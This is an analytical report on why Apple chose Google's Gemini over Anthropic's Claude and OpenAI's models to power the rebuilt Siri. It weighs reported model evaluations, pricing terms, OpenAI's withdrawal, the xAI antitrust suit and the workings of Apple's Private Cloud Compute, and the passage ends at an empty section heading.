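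Apple's plans for dividing the work seem to have changed during the autumn. In September AppleInsider assumed the planner was one of Apple's own models, because planning involves personal data on the device. iClarified's *Apple to Launch AI-Powered Search Engine for Siri, May Use Google's Gemini* (2025) reported that Apple was considering Gemini for planning as well as summarising. By 5 November Bloomberg was reporting that Gemini would do both. Planning is much more central to an assistant than summarising web pages, so Google ended up with a larger role than some readers of the September story expected. Gemini may have done well in the evaluation, or Apple's own planner may have disappointed.

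The code names are confusing too. In August, Gemini was a candidate for Glenwood, the rival of Linwood. In September, Bloomberg described Linwood as the technology that "lays the groundwork" for the search feature, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence & Siri Revamp In 2026*, but Google's model might supply part of that feature. Apple may have started to combine the two projects, keeping the software it had built for Linwood and replacing some of the models inside it. That would also fit Bloomberg's November report that some Siri features would keep using Apple's models.

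### The result in November

Gurman reported in his weekly column on 2 November that Apple had compared models from Anthropic and Google. Apple decided that Anthropic "offered a better model" but that Google "made more sense financially", according to the passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Linked List* (2025). Gurman attributed the financial advantage partly to Apple's existing search relationship with Google.

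Apple had chosen Google by early November but probably had not signed the contract. Gurman wrote that Apple "is paying" Google for a custom model, but three days later Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) reported that the companies were still finalising an agreement after "an extensive evaluation period".

It is less clear how far behind Gemini was. On 3 November Gurman discussed the deal on TBPN, a technology talk show. According to TBPN Digest's *Mark Gurman on Apple's secret Gemini deal, Siri's brand damage* (2025), a machine-made summary of the interview, Apple judged the two models roughly equal. What Gurman himself wrote the day before is better evidence than an automatic summary. But he may have meant much the same thing both times, if Apple thought Claude's lead was too small to pay for.

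The summary also describes Anthropic as the frontrunner until about two months before the deal, which would date the change to around the beginning of September, when Apple agreed to evaluate Google's model. Gurman repeated the general story in January 2026, telling TBPN that Apple had been "going to rebuild Siri around Claude" and had not planned to use Google until a few months earlier, according to MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026). His account has been consistent, but it comes from one reporter.

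Gruber argued that Apple had not settled for second best by choosing Gemini. He compared the choice to test-driving a Mercedes and a BMW, slightly preferring the Mercedes, and buying the BMW because the dealer offered a much better price. His evidence was his own use of the companies' chatbots, where small differences in quality are easier to overlook than in an assistant that acts on a person's behalf. Whether the comparison holds depends on test results that only Apple and perhaps the suppliers have seen.

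### What remains unknown

Nobody has published the requests that Apple used in its tests. If most were as basic as Apple World Today's description suggests, several models may have answered nearly all of them correctly, and a few hard requests would have decided the ranking. It is also unknown how Apple graded the answers. It could have had people choose the better of two answers, used another model as the grader, or checked automatically whether the model produced the right app action. Fluency may sway people who compare written answers, but it would not affect an automatic check.

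We would need the scores to tell whether Claude's lead was meaningful. On a test of 500 requests, a model that gets 92% right beats one that gets 90% right by only ten answers, a gap that chance could easily produce. Chance would be very unlikely to explain a lead of 15 percentage points, and a lead that large would make Apple's choice of Gemini much more surprising.

Apple also has not disclosed which versions it compared. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models between June and November, so Apple may have tested one version of Claude at the start of the contest and another at the end. Google's entry may have changed even more, from a public version of Gemini to one made for Apple. MacStories guessed in November that Apple's version would be based on a fast model in the upcoming Gemini 3 series, but acknowledged that the public might never find out.

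No source reports how much weight Apple gave to accuracy, speed, running costs, price or ease of adaptation. Gurman's column implies that money outweighed a difference in quality, but it does not show how large a difference Apple would have accepted.

### Was Claude the best model or Gemini the "most capable foundation"?

Apple's statement in January seems to contradict Gurman's reports. One of them could be wrong. Gurman's sources might have exaggerated Claude's lead, and Apple had an obvious reason to praise the supplier it had just chosen. But both could also be true.

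Gemini may have improved between the tests and the statement. Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, and TidBITS credits it with showing that Google could compete fully with OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemini 3 probably came too late to explain Apple's original choice. MacStories was still waiting for it on 6 November, four days after Gurman reported that Google had won. Google could have shown Apple an early version, but no source reports that it did, or that Apple repeated its comparison before January.

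Newer versions could still explain the wording of the statement. By then Apple was committing itself for several years, so it had reason to consider the models it would receive later. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes plans for two successive Gemini-based models for Apple, called versions 10 and 11. Version 11 would be more capable. If Apple was judging what Google would deliver over the whole agreement, its tests from the previous summer mattered less.

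Another possibility is that the task changed. Apple's first tests reportedly covered basic requests, while the September evaluation accompanied plans for web answers, and a model could do better on one than on the other. Bloomberg's reporting supports the change in Apple's needs, but it doesn't include any claim that Gemini beat Claude at summarising or any other task. Gurman's November column suggests otherwise, since he wrote after the bake-off had ended that Anthropic had the better model overall.

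MacStories suggested a more specific reason why web answers might favour Google. Anthropic relied on another company's search index, so MacStories concluded that it could not have been a candidate for an answer engine. But Cult of Mac reported that Apple was testing Anthropic's model in September, when Apple was already planning the answer engine. And in June 2026 Craig Federighi said that Apple does not use Google Search as the foundation of Siri's knowledge, according to 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. Siri gets its information from Apple's own World Knowledge Service, which the company had been building for years. Google's index may have looked attractive in 2025, but Apple could use Gemini without it.

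The word "foundation" offers a better explanation, because Apple used Google's technology for much more than answering questions. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said in June 2026 that Apple had refined four of its five new models on the outputs of Google's most advanced Gemini models, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). This distillation meant that even the models on the phone could benefit from Gemini. The fifth model, AFM Cloud Pro, handles the hardest requests and runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud.

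Besides handling Siri requests well, a supplier for that project had to let Apple train other models on its model's outputs, adapt a large model to Apple's needs and, as it turned out, provide computing capacity. Apple has never explained what it meant by "capable", but Google could have been the most capable supplier in this wider sense even if Claude gave better answers in the tests. Apple's executives have described these uses on the record, so this explanation has firmer support than the others, but it still rests on what Apple did in 2026. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the Gemini model would run on Apple's own servers, so Apple probably did not originally choose Google for its cloud capacity.

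## How much did price count in choosing Google over Anthropic?

According to all the reporting, Anthropic asked more for Claude than Google asked for Gemini, but the size of the difference is much less certain. None of the companies has published a price, and reported figures for Claude range from about $1.5 billion to several billion dollars a year. Over three years, the gap between the two offers could be anywhere from $1.5 billion to well over $7 billion.

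### The reported prices

Bloomberg's first story about the talks, on 30 June 2025, already described a dispute over price. Anthropic wanted "a multibillion-dollar annual fee that increases sharply each year", according to the story as quoted in 9to5Mac (2025). Apple had not accepted these preliminary terms and was considering OpenAI or another supplier instead.

A more exact figure appeared on 3 September, when news broke that Apple would evaluate Google's model. Anthropic had asked for more than $1.5 billion a year and Google had accepted better terms, according to TBPN Digest's *Apple strikes deal with Google to test Gemini-powered Siri* (2025). That page is a machine-generated summary, so it is a weak source for the figure. But Novyny.LIVE's *Apple to integrate Google's Gemini AI into Siri*, relaying a CNET article, also credits Gurman with a figure of roughly $1.5 billion.

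The June and September figures do not quite match, since "multibillion" should mean at least $2 billion and the September figure was $1.5 billion. Anthropic may have lowered its price over the summer, or $1.5 billion may have been the fee for the first year, with the June description also covering later, more expensive years.

Bloomberg reported on 5 November that the price for Google's model was about $1 billion a year. The two companies did not disclose the terms when they confirmed the agreement on 12 January 2026, and Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) repeated the earlier figure. The Financial Times then reported that the deal would be a cloud computing contract, which could bring Google several billion dollars over time. Its source was one person familiar with the agreement, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple will pay billions for Gemini; OpenAI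 decided against Siri deal*. Gene Munster, an analyst at Deepwater Asset Management, valued the deal at $5 billion, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Google Gemini Deal Could Be Worth $5 Billion* (2026).

9to5Mac took the Financial Times story as rough confirmation of $1 billion a year. The story is consistent with that rate, and five years of it would total $5 billion, Munster's figure. But neither Apple nor Google has said how long their "multi-year" deal lasts, so outsiders can't work out the annual price from the total.

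In late January, according to the transcript in TBPN's *Full Interview* (2026), Gurman said Anthropic had wanted "several billion dollars a year", with the price doubling annually for about the next three years. He also said Apple had paid its former AI chief, John Giannandrea, $25 million a year for eight years and was now paying Google four to eight times "that", or a little more. If he meant the eight-year total of $200 million, the range is $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion, in line with his November report.

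The doubling is the least certain detail. In November, TBPN Digest's *Mark Gurman on Apple's secret Gemini deal* (2025) attributed a very similar demand to OpenAI: at least $1 billion in the first year, doubling annually for three years, plus an investment stake. Both companies may have asked for such terms, or the software that wrote the summary may have confused them. A transcript in which Gurman names Anthropic is better evidence than a summary, and Bloomberg had already reported in June that Anthropic wanted a steeply rising fee. The rise is therefore fairly well supported, but the exact rate depends on a remark in conversation.

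### What the offers would have cost

The table works out what Apple would have paid over three years on different readings of these reports, in billions of dollars.

| Terms | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, flat fee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic, flat fee | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Anthropic, fee doubling each year | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 10.5 |
| OpenAI, fee doubling each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

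The $10.5 billion total combines the September figure with Gurman's January account, and the two may describe different offers. But the total averages $3.5 billion a year, which fits "several billion" much better than a flat $1.5 billion does. If Anthropic wanted $2 billion in the first year and the fee doubled in each of the next two, the total would be $14 billion.

If Anthropic's fee had doubled each year, Claude would have cost $500 million more than Gemini in the first year and $5 billion more in the third. The increases would have mattered little if Apple expected to replace the outside model quickly. Gurman said some people at Apple still regarded Google's technology as a stopgap in January, but he expected the partnership to last longer than three years. If the fee had kept doubling, a fourth year of Claude would have cost $12 billion, more than the first three years combined.

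### Who pays when use grows

The form of a contract can matter as much as the price. Under a fixed licence, the buyer pays a set sum to use a model and runs it on its own servers. If people use the assistant twice as much, the fee stays the same, but the buyer has to pay for more servers and electricity. Under a fee per use, the supplier runs the model and charges for each request, usually according to how much text the model reads and writes. If use doubles, the buyer's bill doubles too, but the supplier has to find enough chips.

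In a cloud contract, the buyer typically commits to spending a set amount on the supplier's computing services over several years. The buyer pays extra for growth only after using up that commitment. If fewer people use its product than expected, the buyer may have paid for capacity it did not need.

The arrangement Bloomberg described in November resembled a fixed licence, because the model was to run on Apple's own servers. Apple had already allocated hardware for it, according to a passage Gruber quotes. Google would have received its $1 billion however much people used Siri, and Apple would have paid for the extra computing if use grew.

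By January the Financial Times was describing the deal as a cloud contract, and *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* also called it a cloud contract "rather than a license". The companies' joint statement, which Stuff's *Perhaps the Gemini deal isn't the Apple AI partnership* reproduces, mentions Google's "cloud technology" alongside its models. Gurman said that month that the chatbot version of Siri planned for later in 2026 would run on Google's servers. The plan may have changed over the winter. The two press figures may also cover different things, with the $1 billion a year paying for the model alone and the several billion paying for both the model and the computing. If so, Apple's annual payments to Google could be well above $1 billion, and the gap between Google's price and Anthropic's, which was for a model to run on Apple's servers, would be smaller than it looks.

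A fee that rises every year is a particular problem for Apple because it includes Siri in the price of its devices. Fortune (2026) puts the number of iPhone users at about 1.5 billion, so a fee of $1.5 billion a year would come to about $1 per user, and about $4 after doubling twice. The cost for each person who could use the new Siri would have been higher, since MacRumors expected it to need an iPhone 15 Pro or newer. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions can pass an increase on to its subscribers, but Apple earns most of its money from a customer when it sells the phone, and would have owed Anthropic more for that customer in each later year.

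The increases may have been reasonable. More people would have been able to use the new Siri as they replaced older phones, so Anthropic could argue that Apple was getting more for its money each year. But by the end of the contract, Apple would have been paying the highest price so far and its assistant would have depended on Claude, leaving it in a weak position to negotiate a renewal.

Growth is expensive with Google's technology too. *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Apple now handles 2.5 billion Siri requests a day and counts Siri AI's server costs as part of the cost of its services business. That is more than 900 billion requests a year. If Apple paid a supplier a tenth of a cent for each, it would owe more than $900 million a year, nearly as much as the reported annual price of Google's model. The number of chargeable requests would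 be smaller, because Apple's devices can answer some without a server. Still, at this volume, changing a per-use fee by a fraction of a cent could change Apple's annual bill by hundreds of millions of dollars.

Apple expects its services business to grow more slowly in the last quarter of 2026 as it absorbs these computing costs, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Forecasts Slower Services Growth as AI Costs Rise* (2026). John Ternus, now Apple's chief executive, said that free use of the server-based features would be limited and that heavier users could buy more through iCloud+, Apple's storage subscription, according to Quintet's *Apple Plans Paid Expanded Access for Heavier Siri AI Cloud Use* (2026). AppleInsider's *Siri AI daily usage limits and fees will launch with iOS 27.3* (2026) reports that the limits and charges arrive with that release. Apple is therefore bearing at least part of the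 cost of growth and passing some on to its heaviest users. It is not known how much of the money goes to Google, and the January 2026 estimates are still the latest for the contract itself.

### Claude inside Apple

Gurman's claim in January that Apple had planned to rebuild Siri around Claude goes further than his June 2025 report, which said Apple's investigation of outside models was still at an early stage. Apple may have settled on Claude during July and August, or Gurman may have later described a strong preference as a plan.

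Gurman also said in the January interview that Apple "runs on Anthropic at this point". By his account, Claude powers many of Apple's internal tools and much of its product development, and Apple has custom versions of Claude on its own servers. Christoffel, in *Apple 'runs on Anthropic,' says Mark Gurman*, thought this made it easy to see why Apple had first pursued Anthropic for Siri. MacRumors and Stuff reported the same remarks, but all three articles rely on the one interview.

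If Gurman is right, some explanations for the breakdown become less likely, because Apple evidently thought highly of Claude and Anthropic was willing to adapt it and let it run on Apple's machines. The companies also agreed on a price for use by Apple's employees, but not for use by its customers, who are thousands of times more numerous. Internal use is an incomplete test, however, because a system safe enough for Apple's engineers might not meet the stricter rules for customers' private data.

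No account of the negotiations from Anthropic's side is known. Gurman's statement that Anthropic was "holding them over a barrel" describes the talks as a disappointed buyer would, and Anthropic may have seen them differently. It would have had to assign engineers to a custom model for an assistant that might never display its name, and it had other customers for their work. It is unclear whether Anthropic overestimated its bargaining position or asked for the lowest price that would have made the work worthwhile.

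### Did price decide it?

The best evidence that price mattered is the timing of the reports. Gurman described the disagreement over fees in June 2025, nearly two months before he reported that Apple had approached Google about the new Siri, so nobody could have invented it afterwards to explain why Google won. His August report and his November column, which Daring Fireball quotes, also gave money as a reason for turning to Google. A later Bloomberg feature also reported that Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year over multiple years, while Google offered terms that Apple could accept, according to The Decoder's *Emergency meetings and failed billion-dollar talks reveal the chaos behind Apple's pivot*.

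These reports all come from Gurman and his employer, so the fact that they match is weaker evidence than independent confirmation would be. The Financial Times had its own source for the deal with Google, but no other news organisation is known to have obtained Anthropic's price independently.

Apple could afford Claude, which is a reason to doubt that price counted for much. *Apple's AI Bet*, a blog post, puts the company's cash and securities at $157 billion in late 2025. Even if the true figure was tens of billions lower, Apple could have paid any of the prices in the table. Gurman expected Apple's revenue for the last three months of 2025 to reach $135 billion to $140 billion, so $1.5 billion was about 1% of one quarter's sales. Apple had also reportedly approved a multibillion-dollar budget for running its own models, so it was willing to spend billions on AI.

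In the January interview Gurman called Apple "extremely frugal". He thought it would have bought Perplexity for up to $5 billion or $6 billion, but not for $15 billion or $20 billion, though it could afford either. For Siri, Apple had to weigh Claude's extra cost against its extra quality. Apple reportedly judged Claude the better model, but by an unknown margin. Even half a billion dollars a year was a lot to pay for a slight improvement, while $10 billion over three years would have been a modest price for repairing one of the iPhone's best-known features if Claude had been far more reliable. Price could decide the choice only because Apple considered Gemini good enough.

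Apple's official reason for choosing Google was the capability of Google's technology, and the companies' joint statement does not mention money. That omission is weak evidence that price was unimportant, because a company has little to gain from telling customers that it chose the cheaper supplier.

Price also explains only part of the change between June and November. Christoffel and The Decoder report that doubts about the future of Google's search deal with Apple at first made Google a less attractive partner. A judge removed most of that doubt in September. Apple had approached Google by 22 August, before the ruling, which suggests that it was already looking elsewhere because of Anthropic's price. Anthropic probably lost a contract it was favoured to win because of its fee, but Google still needed an acceptable model and a business relationship with Apple that the court would not disrupt.

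### Why would Google accept so little?

In November 2025, Gruber pointed out that if $1 billion a year was a bargain for Apple, it was a strange price for Google to accept. Google had reportedly invested more than $100 billion in AI and had just passed $100 billion in quarterly revenue, so an extra billion a year was negligible. He also noted that the fee equalled about 5% of what Google pays Apple for search traffic. He tentatively suggested that Google saw a strategic advantage in keeping Apple from working with OpenAI or Anthropic.

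Google's costs help explain the low price. It had already developed Gemini for its own products, so its main added expense in supplying Apple was adapting the model. Under the November plan, it would not have had to provide the servers. Anthropic had also already trained Claude, but it depended on selling access to its models to fund the next ones, whereas Google could fund Gemini from its advertising revenue. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* gives another explanation, that Apple had kept the price down by playing its suppliers against each other. That fits the timing, since Apple was still testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models when it agreed to evaluate Google's.

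Others thought Google wanted more than the fee. Fortune suggested that access to iPhone users mattered more, and that Google might eventually receive a share of the revenue from products they found and bought through Siri. According to a transcript on StationLM, one of TBPN's hosts predicted that the payments would reverse and Google would pay Apple for Siri's queries, because it would earn money from them. Neither idea matches the deal as Gurman described it. TBPN Digest's summary of his November interview says that Apple pays Google for the model with no revenue share, and in January he said the new Siri contained no Google services: "It's literally a model." Google could earn money from Siri's users only under a new agreement or under terms that nobody has reported.

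Google might also gain bargaining power. Parmy Olson argued in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* (2026) that Apple risked relying too much on a competitor and giving it leverage. Gruber had expected the opposite in November, because he assumed that the companies would keep the arrangement quiet and that Apple could switch suppliers without explaining why. The public announcement in January weakened that argument, and so did Apple's later extensive use of Gemini in building its own models. A low opening price would make sense for a supplier that expected its customer to find leaving difficult. Whether Google can take advantage of that difficulty depends on the contract's length and renewal terms, which the companies have not disclosed.

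## Did OpenAI lose the contract or decline it?

OpenAI had won the 2024 contest to supply the optional chatbot, which gave it an advantage when Apple looked for a model to put inside Siri, but Google got that bigger job. Bloomberg reported that Google won a competition run by Apple, whereas a person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that OpenAI had chosen not to take the job. These accounts can both be true if OpenAI pulled out of a contest it was already unlikely to win. Nobody has reported that Apple offered OpenAI a contract.

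### Two accounts of the same autumn

The Financial Times published its story in January 2026, within days of Apple and Google's announcement. Its source said that OpenAI had taken "a conscious decision to not become the custom model provider for Apple" the previous autumn, as quoted by 9to5Mac. OpenAI wanted to concentrate on building its own AI device instead. The company declined to comment.

Four months later, Bloomberg reported a different explanation. OpenAI "wasn't interested" in the larger role because it felt burned by the ChatGPT partnership, according to the Bloomberg story quoted in Daring Fireball's *Gurman Reports that OpenAI Is Unhappy With Apple Deal* (2026). An unnamed OpenAI executive added that Apple had enough market power to dictate terms.

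OpenAI could have had both reasons, but each was convenient when OpenAI gave it. In January, Apple had just picked Google, and an ambitious device was a flattering explanation. In May, OpenAI was considering legal action against Apple, so it helped to say that Apple had treated it badly. Gruber thought the May claim would be easier to believe if OpenAI had made it before the Google deal became public. The Financial Times story shows that people close to OpenAI were already saying something similar in January, but Bloomberg had reported Google's victory two months earlier.

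In *OpenAI Picks An Apple Fight*, Siegler thought the executive's remark about market power sounded more like a complaint about Apple's terms than about the earlier partnership. If so, OpenAI was in much the same position as Anthropic and might have taken the work if Apple had offered better terms.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was already unhappy before the autumn. In September 2026 it told a court that Apple's integration of ChatGPT had clearly been "dramatically underperforming" by August 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued both firms, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’*. The statement helps OpenAI's defence, since an integration that few people used can hardly have shut out a competitor, but it still makes the "burned" explanation more plausible.

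People on Apple's side had their own interest in showing that the company had picked the best technology. A person with knowledge of the decision told the Financial Times that Apple chose Gemini after Google closed the gap with OpenAI in model performance, according to iDrop News' *Why Apple Chose Google’s Brain Over OpenAI’s Ambition*. Open Magazine's *Apple, Google and OpenAI* goes further and reports that Gemini outperformed its rivals under sustained testing. That is hard to reconcile with Gurman's report that Apple thought Anthropic's Claude was better, though Gemini could have outperformed OpenAI's models but not Claude.

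### What was left to decline?

OpenAI had a much bigger opportunity to turn down in June 2025 than in the autumn. By the end of June, Apple had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for versions of their models that could run on Apple's servers, and iDrop News infers that OpenAI was at least willing to listen. By 22 August, Google was training a custom model. Apple was reportedly still testing OpenAI's models in early September, but on 2 November Gurman described a choice between Anthropic and Google.

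OpenAI therefore seems to have left the contest between early September and early November, when its source says it made the "conscious decision". But those dates would also fit if Apple had eliminated it.

Apple and Google were still finalising their agreement on 5 November, so Apple could in principle have switched suppliers. But a supplier that started work in October would have been well behind Google on a model that Apple wanted to release the following spring. It would also have had to overtake Claude, which Apple had preferred since June. By then OpenAI was probably giving up only a small chance of winning the contract.

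As 9to5Mac noted, the source's wording does not show that Apple made an offer. OpenAI may only have decided that it would refuse if asked. Later retellings omit this distinction. Bloomberg's sources said that OpenAI "wasn't interested", but The Next Web, drawing on Bloomberg's report, wrote in *OpenAI is preparing to sue Apple over a partnership* that Apple had considered OpenAI for the role and OpenAI had declined.

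A supplier can also decline a job by asking for more than the buyer will pay, and OpenAI may have done this. According to the automatic summary of Gurman's November interview, OpenAI wanted a fee that doubled every year, though the summary may have confused it with Anthropic. If the summary is right, OpenAI was interested enough to name a price, and there is little difference between losing the contract and declining it, because Apple could regard the bid as unreasonable while OpenAI regarded it as a refusal to work for less.

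OpenAI most likely took part in the early tests, found the terms or the prospects unattractive, and stopped competing once Apple was leaning towards Google. This is an inference from the dates. The claim that OpenAI made a deliberate choice still comes only from unnamed people on its own side.

### The device and the conflict of interest

In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io, a device start-up co-founded by Apple's former design chief, Jony Ive, for nearly $6.5 billion in stock. Ive has insisted that the device will not be a smartphone. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in December 2025 that he saw Apple as the company's primary long-term rival, according to *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple* (Kahn and Nolan, 2026). Altman hopes the device will compete with the phone as the main way people use AI assistants.

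This gave both companies reason to be wary of a deeper partnership. OpenAI would have assigned engineers to improve the assistant on the product it hoped to displace. Apple would have relied on a competitor for the most important part of Siri, and that competitor could have raised its price or kept its best work for its own device at renewal. A supplier also learns a good deal about its customer's plans, and Kahn and Nolan suggest that Apple's reliance on ChatGPT had given OpenAI a good view of what its device would compete with.

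OpenAI was also hiring Apple's people. Two former Apple executives, Tang Tan and Evans Hankey, run the device business, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had offered Apple's hardware engineers stock worth millions more than Apple gave them. Apple's executives were "fuming", according to The Next Web.

Apple sued OpenAI on 10 July 2026, accusing it of using stolen trade secrets to "jumpstart its hardware efforts", according to Zimmermann's *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets* (2026). Apple then sent legal letters to dozens of its former employees who now work at OpenAI, seeking evidence for the case, according to iClarified's *Apple Sends Legal Warnings to Dozens of Former Employees Now at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it knew of no evidence that the complaint had merit, and the defendants agreed to a forensic inspection, according to The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI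 over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026). In October OpenAI alleged in turn that one of its own former employees had given Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

The lawsuit came too late to have influenced Apple's choice, but some analysts think OpenAI's earlier purchase of io did. "When Jony Ive was hired by OpenAI, that changed the tide", the analyst Gene Munster told the Financial Times, as quoted by iDrop News. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly walked away from Apple* (2026) raised the possibility that Apple saw OpenAI's device as a threat but was not much worried by Google's Pixel phones.

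These are outsiders' inferences about Apple's motives. The Financial Times source named the device as OpenAI's reason for staying out, and no one has reported that Apple's executives rated OpenAI lower because of it. The timing also weakens Munster's version. OpenAI announced the purchase in May, and Apple was still discussing a custom model with OpenAI in late June, so it evidently did not consider the device disqualifying then. Apple may have become more worried as more of its engineers left, and with Google available it had little reason to take the risk.

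### ChatGPT in Siri after the Google agreement

The agreement with Google did not remove ChatGPT from Apple's devices. An Apple spokesperson told The Information in January 2026 that it would not affect the arrangement with OpenAI, according to The Decoder. Users could still send a question to ChatGPT through Siri, but a Siri that could answer general questions itself gave them less reason to. Munster predicted that the integration would "die on the vine".

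OpenAI's partnership with Apple had never done well. MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hoped for billions of dollars a year from new subscribers, and that Apple seemingly encouraged this hope by comparing the opportunity to its search deal with Google. A source told The Information that the partnership brought almost no additional traffic. OpenAI complained that people had to say or type "ChatGPT" to reach it, and that Siri showed less of each answer than the ChatGPT app did. It also thought Apple had barely advertised the feature. According to OpenAI's own user studies, Apple's customers much preferred the separate app.

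On 14 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had hired an outside law firm and might send Apple a notice alleging breach of contract, possibly without filing a full lawsuit at first (Bloomberg Law, *Apple-OpenAI Alliance Frays, Setting Up Possible Legal Fight*, 2026). The New York Times, which had its own source for the story, reported that OpenAI had been trying for months to renegotiate and that the threat could be a negotiating tactic (*OpenAI considers legal action against Apple in strained relationship*, 2026). Apple declined to comment.

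It is doubtful that OpenAI had a case. Gruber noted that Bloomberg's story did not identify any term that Apple allegedly broke, and that expecting a deeper integration is different from having a contractual right to one. Siegler guessed that Apple's lawyers would never have promised particular results. By late September OpenAI had put its complaints into a court document, but only in its defence against xAI, as AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026) explains. No reports have emerged that OpenAI sued over the ChatGPT contract.

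Meanwhile, Apple was planning to end ChatGPT's position as the only outside chatbot in Siri. The Next Web reported in May that iOS 27 would include a system called Extensions, which would let people install chatbots from the App Store and choose which one handled their Siri questions, writing tasks and image requests. Apple was testing it with Claude and Gemini. People could then send questions to Claude or ChatGPT even though Siri itself was built with Google's technology. MacRumors suggested that the new system might still promote ChatGPT better than the old arrangement had.

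### The xAI lawsuit

On 25 August 2025 two of Musk's companies, the Grok maker xAI and the social media company X Corp, sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk had accused Apple two weeks earlier of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store rankings, and that the plaintiffs accused Apple and OpenAI of working together to thwart competition in AI. According to PPC Land, the plaintiffs put Apple's share of the American smartphone market at about 65%. They argued that Apple had illegally shut out other chatbots by building only ChatGPT into Apple Intelligence.

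ChatGPT was the only outside chatbot in Siri, but the contract did not necessarily rule out others. Apple said in a filing on 30 September 2025 that it was "widely known that Apple intends to partner with other generative AI chatbots", even if it had teamed up with OpenAI first (Bloomberg Law, *Apple Denies Harming Musk’s xAI by Teaming Up With OpenAI*, 2025). It called xAI's claims "speculation on top of speculation" (MacRumors, *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal*, 2025). An OpenAI executive told Bloomberg in May 2026 that the partnership had never been exclusive.

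The earlier record supports Apple and OpenAI's denial that their deal was exclusive, though both had an obvious interest in denying it once xAI had sued them. Federighi named Gemini as a possible addition the same day Apple announced the ChatGPT arrangement, and Apple reopened talks with Google months before the lawsuit.

Apple's argument was about chatbots that users choose, so it is little evidence of how the company was choosing the model inside Siri, even though the competition for that role was then at its height. The lawsuit could have made Apple more cautious about giving OpenAI a larger role, since the plaintiffs were already calling its existing role a conspiracy. No source has reported that it did, and news of Apple's approach to Google had appeared three days before xAI sued.

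Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case on 13 November 2025 but said he was not ruling on the merits, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). On 14 September 2026 X Corp and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now known, dropped their claims against Apple "with prejudice", which prevents them from filing the same claims again, according to Katz's *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (2026). The filing gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026).

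OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the settlement, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining claims against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports that the court refused because it found the settlement irrelevant to those claims. OpenAI had to defend the ChatGPT arrangement without Apple, and that same month it told the court how badly the arrangement had performed.

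## What did Apple's privacy rules and servers require of a supplier?

In June 2025 Apple asked Anthropic and OpenAI for versions of their models that could run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own servers, and by August Google was training one too. A supplier would have to adapt its model to Apple's hardware and would not be able to see users' requests. All three companies at least discussed these conditions, so privacy alone does not explain why Apple chose Google. The model's size was harder to accommodate, and in June 2026 Apple announced that its most powerful model would run in Google's data centres.

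### How a request passes through Private Cloud Compute

A language model has to read a request to answer it, whereas an encrypted messaging service can carry a message without reading it because only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review of Apple's design, notes that the technique does not yet scale to large language models. Apple therefore lets the server read the request and tries to prevent anyone else from reading it.

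Apple's 2024 account of the system, *Private Cloud Compute*, describes the route in detail. Suppose someone asks for a comparison of two insurance offers in their email.

1. A model on the phone works out whether it can do the task itself. If it can't, the phone sends only the data relevant to the request, according to Apple. Here that means the two emails.
2. The phone adds the name of the model it needs and a single-use credential, which shows that the request is legitimate without revealing who made it.
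3. A load balancer, the program that spreads work across servers, offers the phone a small group of servers that are probably free. It does not know who is asking, so it can't steer one person's requests to a server that an attacker controls.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate and a cryptographic measurement of its software. It encrypts the request only for servers whose software appears in a public log.
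5. The encrypted request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
6. The server decrypts the emails, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The check in the fourth step, known as attestation, separates this system from an ordinary cloud service with a strict privacy policy. If Apple secretly installed a version that kept copies of emails, its measurement would not match any entry in the log, and phones would not use it. Adding that version to the log would let outside researchers find it. Apple promised to publish every version of the software within 90 days of logging it and to pay people who find serious flaws.

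Apple set five requirements for the system. The server must use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it. Technical measures must enforce this. Staff must have no special access, even during an outage, so Apple left out remote login and general-purpose logging. An attacker must not be able to target one user without attacking the whole system. Researchers must be able to verify all of this themselves. Trail of Bits called the design "exceptional" and judged that it went further than most other cloud AI.

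### Why a supplier's ordinary service would not do

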